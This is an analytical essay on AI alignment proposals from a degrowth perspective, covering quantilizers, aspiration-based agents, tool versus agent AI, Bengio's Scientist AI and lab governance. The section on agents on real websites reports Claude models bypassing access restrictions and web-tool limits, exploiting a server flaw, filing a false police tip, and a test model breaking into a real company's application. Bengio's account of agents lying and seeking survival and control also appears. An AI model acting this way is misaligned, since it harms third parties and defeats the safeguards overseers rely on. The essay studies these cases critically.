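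This is still a single target, so the argument about maximisers applies again. Using the smaller margin does prevent one goal from compensating for the other, which Vrizzi and O'Neill's score allows. The reader also had a good reply, that an agent with many thresholds would find it harder to neglect unlisted things, since most of them are connected to something on the list. This favours a broad framework like the Doughnut over GDP, though it gives no guarantee.

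Armstrong's argument shows that satisficing permits extreme plans, but not that a satisficer would choose one. Usually many plans are good enough, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it picks. Much of a satisficer's safety therefore depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random from plans that resemble what people would do. It starts with a range of possible actions, each with a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It then ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top 10%, for example, and picks one of those at random.

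If the quantilizer keeps only a share *q* of the original probability, no action becomes more than *1/q* times as likely as before. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most *1/q* times what it would be if the AI picked from the original range. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives this limit as 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

Suppose a system chooses from 10,000 equally likely plans. The highest-scoring plan would do €1 billion of damage that the score leaves out.

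| Method | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 1 in 10,000 | €100,000 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | €1 million |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | €10 million |
| Highest score | Certain | €1 billion |

The quantilizer is much safer than the maximiser here, but its guarantee depends on how safe the original range is. *When to use quantilization* explains that people may leave a type of failure out of the score, but they are less likely to forget one they often cause themselves. If ordinary human plans carry a serious risk of disaster, a quantilizer can multiply that risk. Small risks also add up. Over 10,000 independent decisions, a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per decision would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

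MIRI replied to Armstrong that a quantilizer would rarely hand a job to a maximiser, because doing that would be bizarre for a person. This argument was more convincing in 2015. People now routinely hand work to AI agents, so a range of actions based on current human behaviour would include doing so.

Quantilizers are also somewhat less capable, because they rarely choose a brilliant plan that no person would think of. A company in a race would be tempted to narrow the choice from the top 10% to the top 1% and then to the top 0.1%, gaining performance and losing safety each time. This temptation might be weaker in a post-growth economy, but only if that economy reduced competition.

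### Aiming for a range

A method from the Potsdam Institute, where both Creutzig and the mathematician Jobst Heitzig work, is closer to what O'Neill and his co-authors have in mind. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, a team that includes Heitzig, replace the score with an "aspiration set" of acceptable results. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for no more than €1 each. With *o* oranges, *a* apples and a total cost of *c*, the acceptable results are:

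*o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10*

Eleven oranges would count as a failure. The agent never combines fruit and money into one number. At each step, it works out which results it can still reach, chooses an action that can keep its expected total within the acceptable set, and then updates its target.

An agent that aims for enough can usually reach an acceptable result in several ways, so it has room to choose a careful one. Dima and colleagues suggest that it could favour actions close to what people normally do, or avoid situations that would let it throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against maximising these safety measures too, and propose that the agent choose partly at random.

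The guarantee applies only to averages. Suppose an agent wants ten oranges and can buy one box, which holds either 4 or 16. If it chooses each size half the time, it gets ten oranges on average but never actually gets ten. That variation is harmless with oranges, but an even chance of a stable climate or a ruined one isn't the same as a climate halfway between. Dima and colleagues propose limiting the variation in results, or setting targets for the probability of particular events.

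The second option suits the Doughnut well. A planner could ask for at least a 95% chance of meeting each of the twelve social minimums and at most a 1% chance of crossing each of the nine planetary boundaries:

*[0.95, 1]¹² × [0, 0.01]⁹*

But the method guarantees success only when the target is possible, and no plan could quickly bring the world back within the seven boundaries it has crossed. The planner would need interim targets, which means deciding how much shortfall and damage to accept for now. The agent also needs an accurate model of how its actions change the world, which might exist for an online shop but doesn't for the world economy.

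### Can language models balance two goals?

Giving a language model several goals doesn't ensure that it will balance them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in simple simulations of 100 steps. In one, the model had to keep two independent levels near 100 while they drifted at random. It earned one point for each unit it added. If a level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

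Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control. With two, they often began well but later lost control of one. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini added 310, 315, 320 and then 325 units to the second level near the end, which took that level almost 11,000 units above its target. The model gained 325 points from the last addition and lost about 110,000, and both figures were available to it.

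In another simulation, the model divided ten units at each step between two totals, and each extra unit was worth less as a total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total from step 11 onwards, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Adding ten more units to the smaller total would have earned nearly seven times as much as adding them to the larger one, even before counting a large penalty for imbalance. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint about the need for balance, performance improved but the failures continued.

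Language models may act like maximisers without being maximisers underneath. One of the researchers' explanations is that training may add up different rewards in proportion to their size, so ten units of one good count the same as five units each of two goods. They suggest rewards with diminishing returns. With a reward of ln(1 + *x*) for *x* units of each good, five of each would earn 3.58, while ten of one would earn 2.40.

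But the models may also have been continuing a pattern in their own earlier outputs. A sequence that rises by five each time looks more like pattern completion than a desire for more, and GPT-4o mini used too little of the resource in a different simulation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose mention this explanation but don't claim to know the mechanism. They publish selected failures without overall failure rates, so it's hard to say how common the problem was, and even harder to say whether late-2026 models still have it.

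Newer agents show signs of a milder version of this problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which a temporary subgoal takes over from the main task. For instance, when an agent needs several pieces of evidence to answer a question, the search for one of them can dominate. A useful next test would be to have current models run a shop with an acceptable range of profit, instead of telling them to maximise profit as Vending-Bench does, and see whether they lie less.

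### Who decides how much is enough?

O'Neill and his co-authors want communities to decide what is enough through democratic deliberation, which they call collective self-limitation. This makes sense for social minimums, which depend on what people think a decent life requires. It's less straightforward for planetary boundaries. Scientists can estimate how the risk rises with carbon dioxide, but how much risk to accept is a political choice. A community that voted for more emissions would also impose the damage on others.

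People would also have to decide whose needs count. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines whether language models prefer outcomes that benefit people, the living world and the AI system's own continued capability. Most citizens' assemblies would probably exclude the AI's capability, particularly if they were worried about losing control of AI. In practice, the companies that train the models choose the goals, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* doesn't explain how an assembly's thresholds would become part of a model's training.

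Measurement would be a problem even if everyone agreed. The Doughnut data in the study are for 2022 and came out in 2025, and no single chatbot conversation or software task changes them noticeably. Vrizzi and O'Neill's agent took up to 1.5 million practice steps to learn to use two levers. An AI system could get that much feedback on the Doughnut only from a simulation, such as the team's COMPASS model. It would then learn to meet its targets in the simulation, even where the simulation is wrong, so Goodhart's law would apply again.

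"Enough" therefore works better as an instruction for a particular task than as a reward based on the state of the planet. A developer can tell a shopping agent to stay within a budget, or a power-grid controller to keep the voltage within limits, and can check the results quickly. A growth-oriented company could do this too, but it has a reason not to if it earns more from a maximiser. The Doughnut is more useful to the people who decide whether and how to use an AI system, because they can notice that a plan is monstrous even when it keeps every indicator within the limits.

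## Would AI tools be safer than AI agents?

O'Neill and colleagues want AI developers to prioritise tool AI, which they define as specialised systems that people use to solve specific problems, over agentic AI, which makes decisions on people's behalf. They worry that people lose autonomy when a machine decides for them, and that agents might deceive people or permanently escape human control. These are separate problems, because an AI system could be safe and still leave its users helpless without it.

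### Illich's two kinds of tool

The worry about autonomy comes from the social critic Ivan Illich, whose 1973 book *Tools for Conviviality* distinguished convivial tools, which let people do more while staying in control of them, from industrial tools, which make people dependent. Industrial tools can lead to what Illich called a radical monopoly. In a city built around cars, for example, people can't get to work on foot and need a car, whatever its make.

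Hot or Cool, a sustainability think tank, gives three criteria for a convivial tool, all of which a bicycle meets. People must be able to use the tool without a specialist's certificate, they must be free not to use it, and it must serve their purposes rather than make them serve it.

O'Neill and his co-authors argue that AI can be convivial as a tool, but not as an agent that reduces human autonomy. But the distinction between tools and agents doesn't match the one between convivial and non-convivial technology very well. A translation app is a tool in their sense, but if one company owns it and employers make their staff use it, it isn't convivial. A free program that sorts someone's photos overnight acts on its own, yet that person can change or delete it. Illich cared about who controls a technology, which is separate from who carries out each action. In an interview with Vetter, Mario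 Pansera, who studies technology and capitalism, complained that degrowth communities often oversimplify technology as either convivial or not.

### Vetter's matrix

Andrea Vetter's own framework, in *The Matrix of Convivial Technology* (2017), is more detailed than that. It draws on Illich and on research with degrowth-oriented groups. The matrix has five dimensions for judging a technology at each of four stages (materials, production, use and infrastructure). Each square contains pairs of opposites, such as "elitist" and "open to anyone".

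Meyers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context*, applied it to predictive maintenance, in which sensors monitor a factory machine and a model predicts when it will need repair. The model only issues alerts, so it is a clear case of tool AI.

| Dimension | Vetter's question | Problems Meyers found |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | What does it bring about between people? | Distant suppliers; workers can't control or adapt an opaque system |
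| Access | Who can build or use it, where and how? | A handful of companies make the chips; firms need outside experts |
| Adaptability | How independent and linkable is it? | Workers can't repair it; it depends on large data infrastructure |
| Bio-interaction | How does it interact with living organisms? | Mining, electronic waste and energy use |
| Appropriateness | Does it make sense in its context? | Not rated separately; Meyers chose a specific case instead |

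Meyers concludes that machine learning would have no place in degrowth if degrowth accepted only convivial technologies. O'Neill and his co-authors cite this work but don't address this conclusion when they argue that AI can be convivial as a tool.

According to Meyers, a degrowth society could still accept some machine learning, because Illich wanted a balance between convivial and other tools. It could try to improve the technology with open-source models, recycled electronics, community-run cloud services and democratic decisions at work about whether to use it. Meyers also admits that the matrix may be too strict for digital technology, since it could rule out every smartphone for being too abstract to understand. Vetter meant the matrix for self-assessment, research and political education, according to the P2P Foundation's summary, so products did not have to pass it.

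Conviviality is therefore a good reason to want AI that people can understand, change and do without, but it is little help in judging whether AI could escape human control.

### What agents did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, provides more evidence on this question. It describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

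Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

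An agent can cause harm without any secret ambition. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models in the July incidents seem to have stayed focused on their assigned tests. One model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. During part of the run, it recognised that it was in an unrelated cloud account and stopped its attack. Anthropic had removed the models' normal cyber safeguards for these tests, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same.

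The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is more pessimistic about the year's incidents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. He hypothesises that models pick up goals from the human text they imitate, and that training by trial and error then leads them to behave as if they were pursuing rewards. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so Bengio expects more capable agents to behave worse unless developers change the training.

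Bengio and Axios disagree about how far the agents strayed from their tasks, but Anthropic's October cases fit both accounts. If a restriction blocks an agent's task, getting round it helps the agent finish. A tool would have prevented at least some of these actions, because a person asked to approve a false police tip would almost certainly have refused. A busy engineer might still have approved a clever way to reach blocked data.

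### A scientist with no stake in the answer

Bengio's alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that estimates what is true and has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build superintelligence more safely. O'Neill and his co-authors compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But AlphaFold is specialized, whereas a Scientist AI would give a probability for almost any true-or-false statement. Scientist AI is non-agentic but not narrow, so it doesn't quite fit their definition of tool AI.

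The first part of the design is how the system treats its training data. Suppose a mayor says that a bridge is safe. A model that imitates text learns to repeat such claims. A Scientist AI would record only that the mayor said so, and treat the bridge's safety as a separate unknown. If the bridge had even odds of being safe, and the mayor would call it safe 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't, then the probability that it is safe becomes:

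*(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54*

The mayor's word hardly changes the estimate, while an engineer's measurements might change it a lot. Similarly, the system could learn that a novelist wrote about a character who would do anything to survive, without acquiring that drive itself.

Under "consequence invariance", developers adjust the system only to explain a fixed set of data better, never because of what happened after somebody used its answers. If developers instead rewarded a system for forecasting bank runs each time a published forecast came true, it could learn to cause panics by predicting them. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't reward this.

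The last part is a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, ordinary code asks it for the probability of harm if it answers, *p₁*, and if it stays silent, *p₀*. The code withholds the answer if:

*ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α*

With a threshold *α* of 1, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because the difference is 2.3. But it allows one that raises the chance from 30% to 45%, where the difference is 0.65, even though the second answer adds far more expected harm. A developer would need a much lower threshold in situations that are already dangerous.

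### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). It was still building the system in November 2026. LawZero has published papers about the design and an experiment in which ordinary language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The researchers discuss whether this ability could help a model detect that it is in training.

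Its most important publication so far is a safety case from July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove, under stated conditions, that:

*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

Before training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data about equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

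These numbers are invented, and the safety case depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many false all-clears that fit together. If a harmful plan needed ten of them, and each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all ten would be one in 10²⁰. But a gap in the data could produce all ten at once. The proof doesn't cover this, because it compares the system with the best estimate from the available data, and that estimate could miss a danger too. Bengio and colleagues also don't provide an algorithm for separating facts from claims, only a list of what one would have to do.

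*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a further problem with the emphasis on honesty, the risk of "strategic delusion", which Owain Evans and colleagues raised in 2021. If an AI system may state only what it believes, training could push it towards convenient beliefs. Consequence invariance should help, because the training doesn't reward convenience, but it wouldn't stop the system from sincerely stating false beliefs.

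According to O'Neill and his co-authors, a non-agentic Scientist AI would bring the scientific benefits of AI "without the existential risks". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes a weaker claim. It says the safety case covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

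### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and worth less money than agents. Suppose a programming job takes 100 steps of ten seconds each. An agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person has to spend a minute approving each step, the job takes almost two hours, and the person has to be paid for most of that time.

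Branwen also makes the technical argument that an agent can learn faster than a system that waits for people to decide, because the agent can choose which experiment to run or which data to look at next. One reply is that language models get most of their knowledge from predicting existing text, which requires no actions. But developers now rely on trial and error to teach models to reason and use software. In 2026 agents do much of commercial software development, so Branwen's prediction has held up well in that industry, at least.

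The commercial part of the argument supports the study's economic thesis. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense. If safer tools earn less, companies competing for profit have an incentive to abandon them that good intentions won't outweigh for long.

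The technical half supports the opposite conclusion. The same web page adds that users want agents, and they would probably still want them in a post-growth economy. A public hospital with a long waiting list would have good reason to use an agent that booked appointments faster, and an army would have reasons unrelated to profit. Post-growth policies would weaken the case for agents somewhat. Caps on electricity would count against them because they use much more of it than simple chatbots do, and a government trying to create jobs might not mind paying people to approve an AI system's actions. But approving actions all day is the sort of monotonous work that O'Neill and his co-authors want AI to take over.

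### From a predictor to an agent

Even a perfect predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, have the predictor estimate the probability of reaching a goal given each one, carry out the action with the highest probability, and repeat. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would behave as if it had the goal in the program. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't rule this out. LawZero is also researching agentic extensions with a guardrail to block harmful actions, but somebody who wanted a dangerous agent could leave the guardrail out.

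A tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* makes this argument, which was inspired by a similar one in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI system itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything. People could refuse, but they would be rejecting the plan they had just been told was best.

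People can also do great harm with a tool that never becomes an agent. A government could use accurate predictions to find dissidents, and a terrorist could ask which of several methods was most likely to work. The guardrail might block such requests, but only if the person asking didn't control it. More computing power should make a Scientist AI's estimates more accurate, which Bengio and Cohen's 2025 paper presents as a safety advantage, but it would also make them more useful to the terrorist.

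### The cost of doing without agents

Keeping a person in charge slows some jobs much more than others. A laboratory experiment may take a week, so waiting a minute for approval makes almost no difference. Bengio and Cohen's team also argues that a predictor can help design experiments without being an agent. Using tools instead of agents should therefore cause fairly little delay in much of science, but a lot in software, where the steps take seconds.

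Companies could also require approval only for the riskiest steps. In the programming example, checking the ten riskiest would cut the time from almost two hours to 27 minutes. Those steps would have to be identified reliably, and a Scientist AI could be most useful for this, since an agent with a trustworthy guardrail would keep most of its speed.

A complete ban on agents would be very hard to enforce. Axios reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some training and delaying some releases, but "neither is stopping". Bengio told the news agency AFP that AI needs treaties and guardrails like those for nuclear arms. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, and they could in principle check how companies train models in large data centres, but they can't look for a short program that turns a downloaded model into an agent on somebody's own computer.

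A ban that failed could also make things worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if governments restrict agents but promote tools, people will build agents anyway and have much better planning tools to put in them. It considers speeding up work on agents so that they arrive while those tools are still weak. Speeding up only makes sense if agents are inevitable and arrive soon. If restrictions held for ten years, researchers could use the time to find out whether guardrails work.

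Governments can restrict agents without banning them. LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it). Affordances are the easiest of the three for an outsider to check. A regulator can't see an AI system's goals, but it can require a company to record which accounts its agents may use, how much money they may spend and which actions need a person's approval. Banks and websites could refuse agents that don't meet these conditions. Anthropic restricted an affordance when it cut its test models' access to the live web, which it could do without first working out why Claude had misbehaved.

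## Would different ownership and governance change what gets built?

O'Neill and colleagues want to change who owns the leading AI laboratories and who decides what they build. They suggest turning the laboratories into non-profits or cooperatives, nationalising them, or creating an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. They also propose governing AI as a global commons, a resource that the people who depend on it look after together, and involving ordinary citizens in decisions that experts now make.

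The paper doesn't specify who would hold which powers, but existing institutions of each kind suggest an answer.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit laboratory | A board bound to a social purpose | Owners no longer profit from haste |
| Worker cooperative | The laboratory's staff | Outside shareholders lose their influence |
| Nationalised laboratory | Ministers and officials | Companies in the same country stop racing |
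| International laboratory | Member governments | Countries stop racing |
| Global commons | Overlapping bodies, from cities to treaty organisations | People who bear the costs get a say |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly chosen members of the public | Public values influence what developers build |

These changes all target the link between the economy's incentives and the AI developers build. None directly prevents the failures of direct alignment that Korinek and Balwit describe, which can happen under any owner, but a laboratory under less pressure could spend longer looking for them.

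### OpenAI's non-profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as roughly the kind of laboratory the study recommends, a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for the common good. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to pay for chips and staff. Microsoft later invested more than $13 billion, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI's non-profit board could still dismiss the chief executive, and it removed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. This episode set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

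OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, while the attorneys general of Delaware and California were reviewing its proposals. In October the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit kept control, and Microsoft got a 27% stake, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). The new form lets OpenAI issue ordinary shares, and OpenAI needed these shares to continue raising billions of dollars (Fortune, 2025).

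The two attorneys general won some safeguards. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's board must consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, when it makes decisions about safety and security. A committee of the non-profit's board can also block a product's release. But Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, regrets that the mission-first rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calls the non-profit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that the non-profit ever imposed its values on the business. The board did assert its power once, by removing Altman, but he returned as chief executive.

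The non-profit also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, while its grants that year came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the non-profit would lose about 400 times what it gave away that year. Its directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they judge whether a model is safe, but delaying a release could greatly reduce the value of the non-profit's own holding.

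OpenAI's need for capital repeatedly changed its non-profit structure but didn't destroy it. The non-profit remains in charge largely because two state officials had the legal power to object. Without outside enforcement, converting other laboratories to non-profits might not protect them for long.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose five trustees elect some of the company's directors but have no financial stake in it. Under the original design, the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and later three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The LessWrong user loops explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that by October 2026 they could elect four of the seven directors, although one of those seats was vacant.

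Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors tied to the trust still make up a majority of the board. But *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) shows that this majority is fragile. The trustees elect three directors on their own. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

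Anthropic's governance protects it from some pressure for profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation can turn down such an offer, and outside investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders. But this structure leaves seven founders in control, which is very far from the democratic ownership O'Neill and his co-authors want.

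The structure didn't stop Anthropic from raising money either. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the public purpose. In November the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may have accepted the public purpose because they don't expect it to cost them much. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test will come when it does.

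Anthropic's plans leave it little room to slow down. By Mowshowitz's count, it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, almost ten times what it raised in the share sale. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. A different legal form can put different people in charge, but they will face many of the same choices as long as the race continues.

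### Would workers be more careful?

A cooperative would give those choices to the staff. OpenAI's employees sided with Altman in 2023, when many hoped to sell their shares at a high price. But in 2026, employees of several companies asked for help preparing a slowdown, and many told Mills they feared their strongest models were unsafe. Staff may now be more cautious than executives, but their votes in a cooperative could change depending on what they stood to gain or lose.

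If 5,000 workers equally owned a laboratory worth $1.5 trillion, the valuation of Anthropic reported in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), each would own $300 million. They would have as much reason to hurry as any shareholder, and the rest of humanity would have no vote. O'Neill and his co-authors accept that everyone has a stake in AI, which is why they then consider public ownership.

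### Public laboratories

In support of nationalisation, the study quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it "insane" for the US government to let a start-up develop superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner wants a government project so that the United States can stay ahead of China. Such a project would end the race between American companies but could worsen the one between countries.

An international laboratory avoids this problem only if it replaces the existing laboratories. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a developer makes every developer less careful. A new public laboratory that joined the race could therefore make things worse, although it would do less harm if it didn't mind losing. If all the developers merged, the race and the danger it causes would disappear. Replacing the existing laboratories would mean persuading competitors to close, which CERN never had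 to do.

CERN also had an easier task in other ways. Its founding agreement requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, whereas a laboratory that published the design of a dangerous AI system would spread the danger. CERN's budget is around $1.5 billion a year, and Anthropic's computing commitments total about 500 times that annual budget.

Control of nuclear weapons is a closer comparison. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, the talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. AI rivals would have a similar argument about who should stop first.

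Public AI projects in 2026 mostly serve other purposes. The European Union plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centres, for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in November, but mainly to make Europe more competitive and less dependent on others. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open language model, Apertus, in 2025, along with details of its training data. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a useful model, but not that they can match the leading companies. LawZero, which has funding from the Canadian and German governments, is closer to the study's proposals. It is developing a safer kind of AI, but has no power over the companies building less safe kinds.

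### Is AI a commons?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared a resource for generations without exhausting it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Everyone could check that the rule was being followed by counting cows. Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* drew eight principles from successful cases like this.

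| Principle | How well AI fits |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Well for advanced chips, badly for models that anyone can copy |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Well for a data centre's water use, badly for worldwide risks |
| Users help make the rules | Billions of people use AI, but a few companies decide |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Possible for large training runs, hard for home computers |
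| Penalties that start small | Useful for minor breaches, too late after a catastrophe |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Courts can do this within a country, but not between rival powers |
| Governments let users organise | Antitrust law may get in the way |
| Layers of organisation for large systems | Cities, states and treaty bodies exist but rarely coordinate on AI |

AI also involves several kinds of resource. Grass that one cow eats is gone for the others, but any number of people can copy a model without using it up. Ostrom's work applies best to the electricity and water that data centres take from their neighbours. The safety of superintelligence is a different problem, because one user can endanger everyone.

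O'Neill and his co-authors favour Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres act at once. In a 2010 article they cite, Ostrom argued that cities and regions shouldn't wait for a global treaty before acting on climate change. This makes sense for emissions, because if nine of ten equal polluters cut theirs, the world gets nine tenths of the benefit. Preventing a dangerous training run depends more on the weakest centre, because a single failure can be enough to let one happen. If ten countries each have an independent 95% chance of preventing one, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%.

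Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could monitor large training runs with the cooperation of a handful of countries. This is encouraging, since most global problems need wider cooperation. Such monitoring would be closer to central control than to a commons, at least for the most dangerous systems.

### What citizens could decide

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider its ban on abortion. Ninety-nine randomly chosen citizens began work in November 2016 and recommended a more liberal law the following April. In a May 2018 referendum, about two thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban. The assembly gave politicians a way to act on a question they had avoided for decades.

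In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a small test model to follow the results. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues described the work in a 2024 paper. It partly answers how public preferences could enter training. But the participants did not decide whether anyone should build a more powerful chatbot, and Anthropic could ignore their choices in its products.

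An assembly would also have to work faster than Ireland's, where the process took 18 months from start to vote. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, it would grow 32-fold in that time. Assemblies are better suited to setting lasting limits, such as whether to permit self-improving AI at all, than to judging each new model.

### Prices, needs and AGI

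O'Neill and his co-authors suggest that AGI could help societies distribute goods by need instead of price, through universal public services. Critics of planning have long argued that a central authority can't compute an efficient plan, but the co-authors think AGI might remove this limit.

The argument goes back to 1920, when the economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a fully socialist economy couldn't calculate costs. A planner choosing between steel and concrete for a bridge wants to use the material that people need less elsewhere. Market prices make that comparison possible, but steel has no market price if the state owns every steelworks and never trades steel. In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that planners could find prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. In 1967 he added that a computer could now solve the equations for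 these prices in less than a second.

Lange was too optimistic about solving the equations. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012 that the time needed to solve a standard planning problem grows with roughly the 3.5th power of its size, so a plan a thousand times as detailed would take about 30 billion times as long. Planners could accept a rough answer, and AGI might find better shortcuts, so this may not be a permanent obstacle.

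Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection is harder to answer with computing power, because a faster computer doesn't give a planner missing information. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, such as a mechanic who can hear that a machine is about to fail. Most of it isn't written down, and it keeps changing. Prices let people respond to it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without having to know why.

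AI could collect more of that information than Hayek imagined. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI can turn local knowledge into data, which makes central decisions more attractive. But the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde has objected to "digital socialism" on the grounds that people also have reasons to mislead a planner. Suppose two towns each need 50 generators, and a planner divides 100 between them in proportion to their requests. If one town asks for 100 and the other honestly asks for 50, the first gets 67 and the second gets 33. A price would make the first town give something up for its extra generators, although a rich town could still outbid a poor one.

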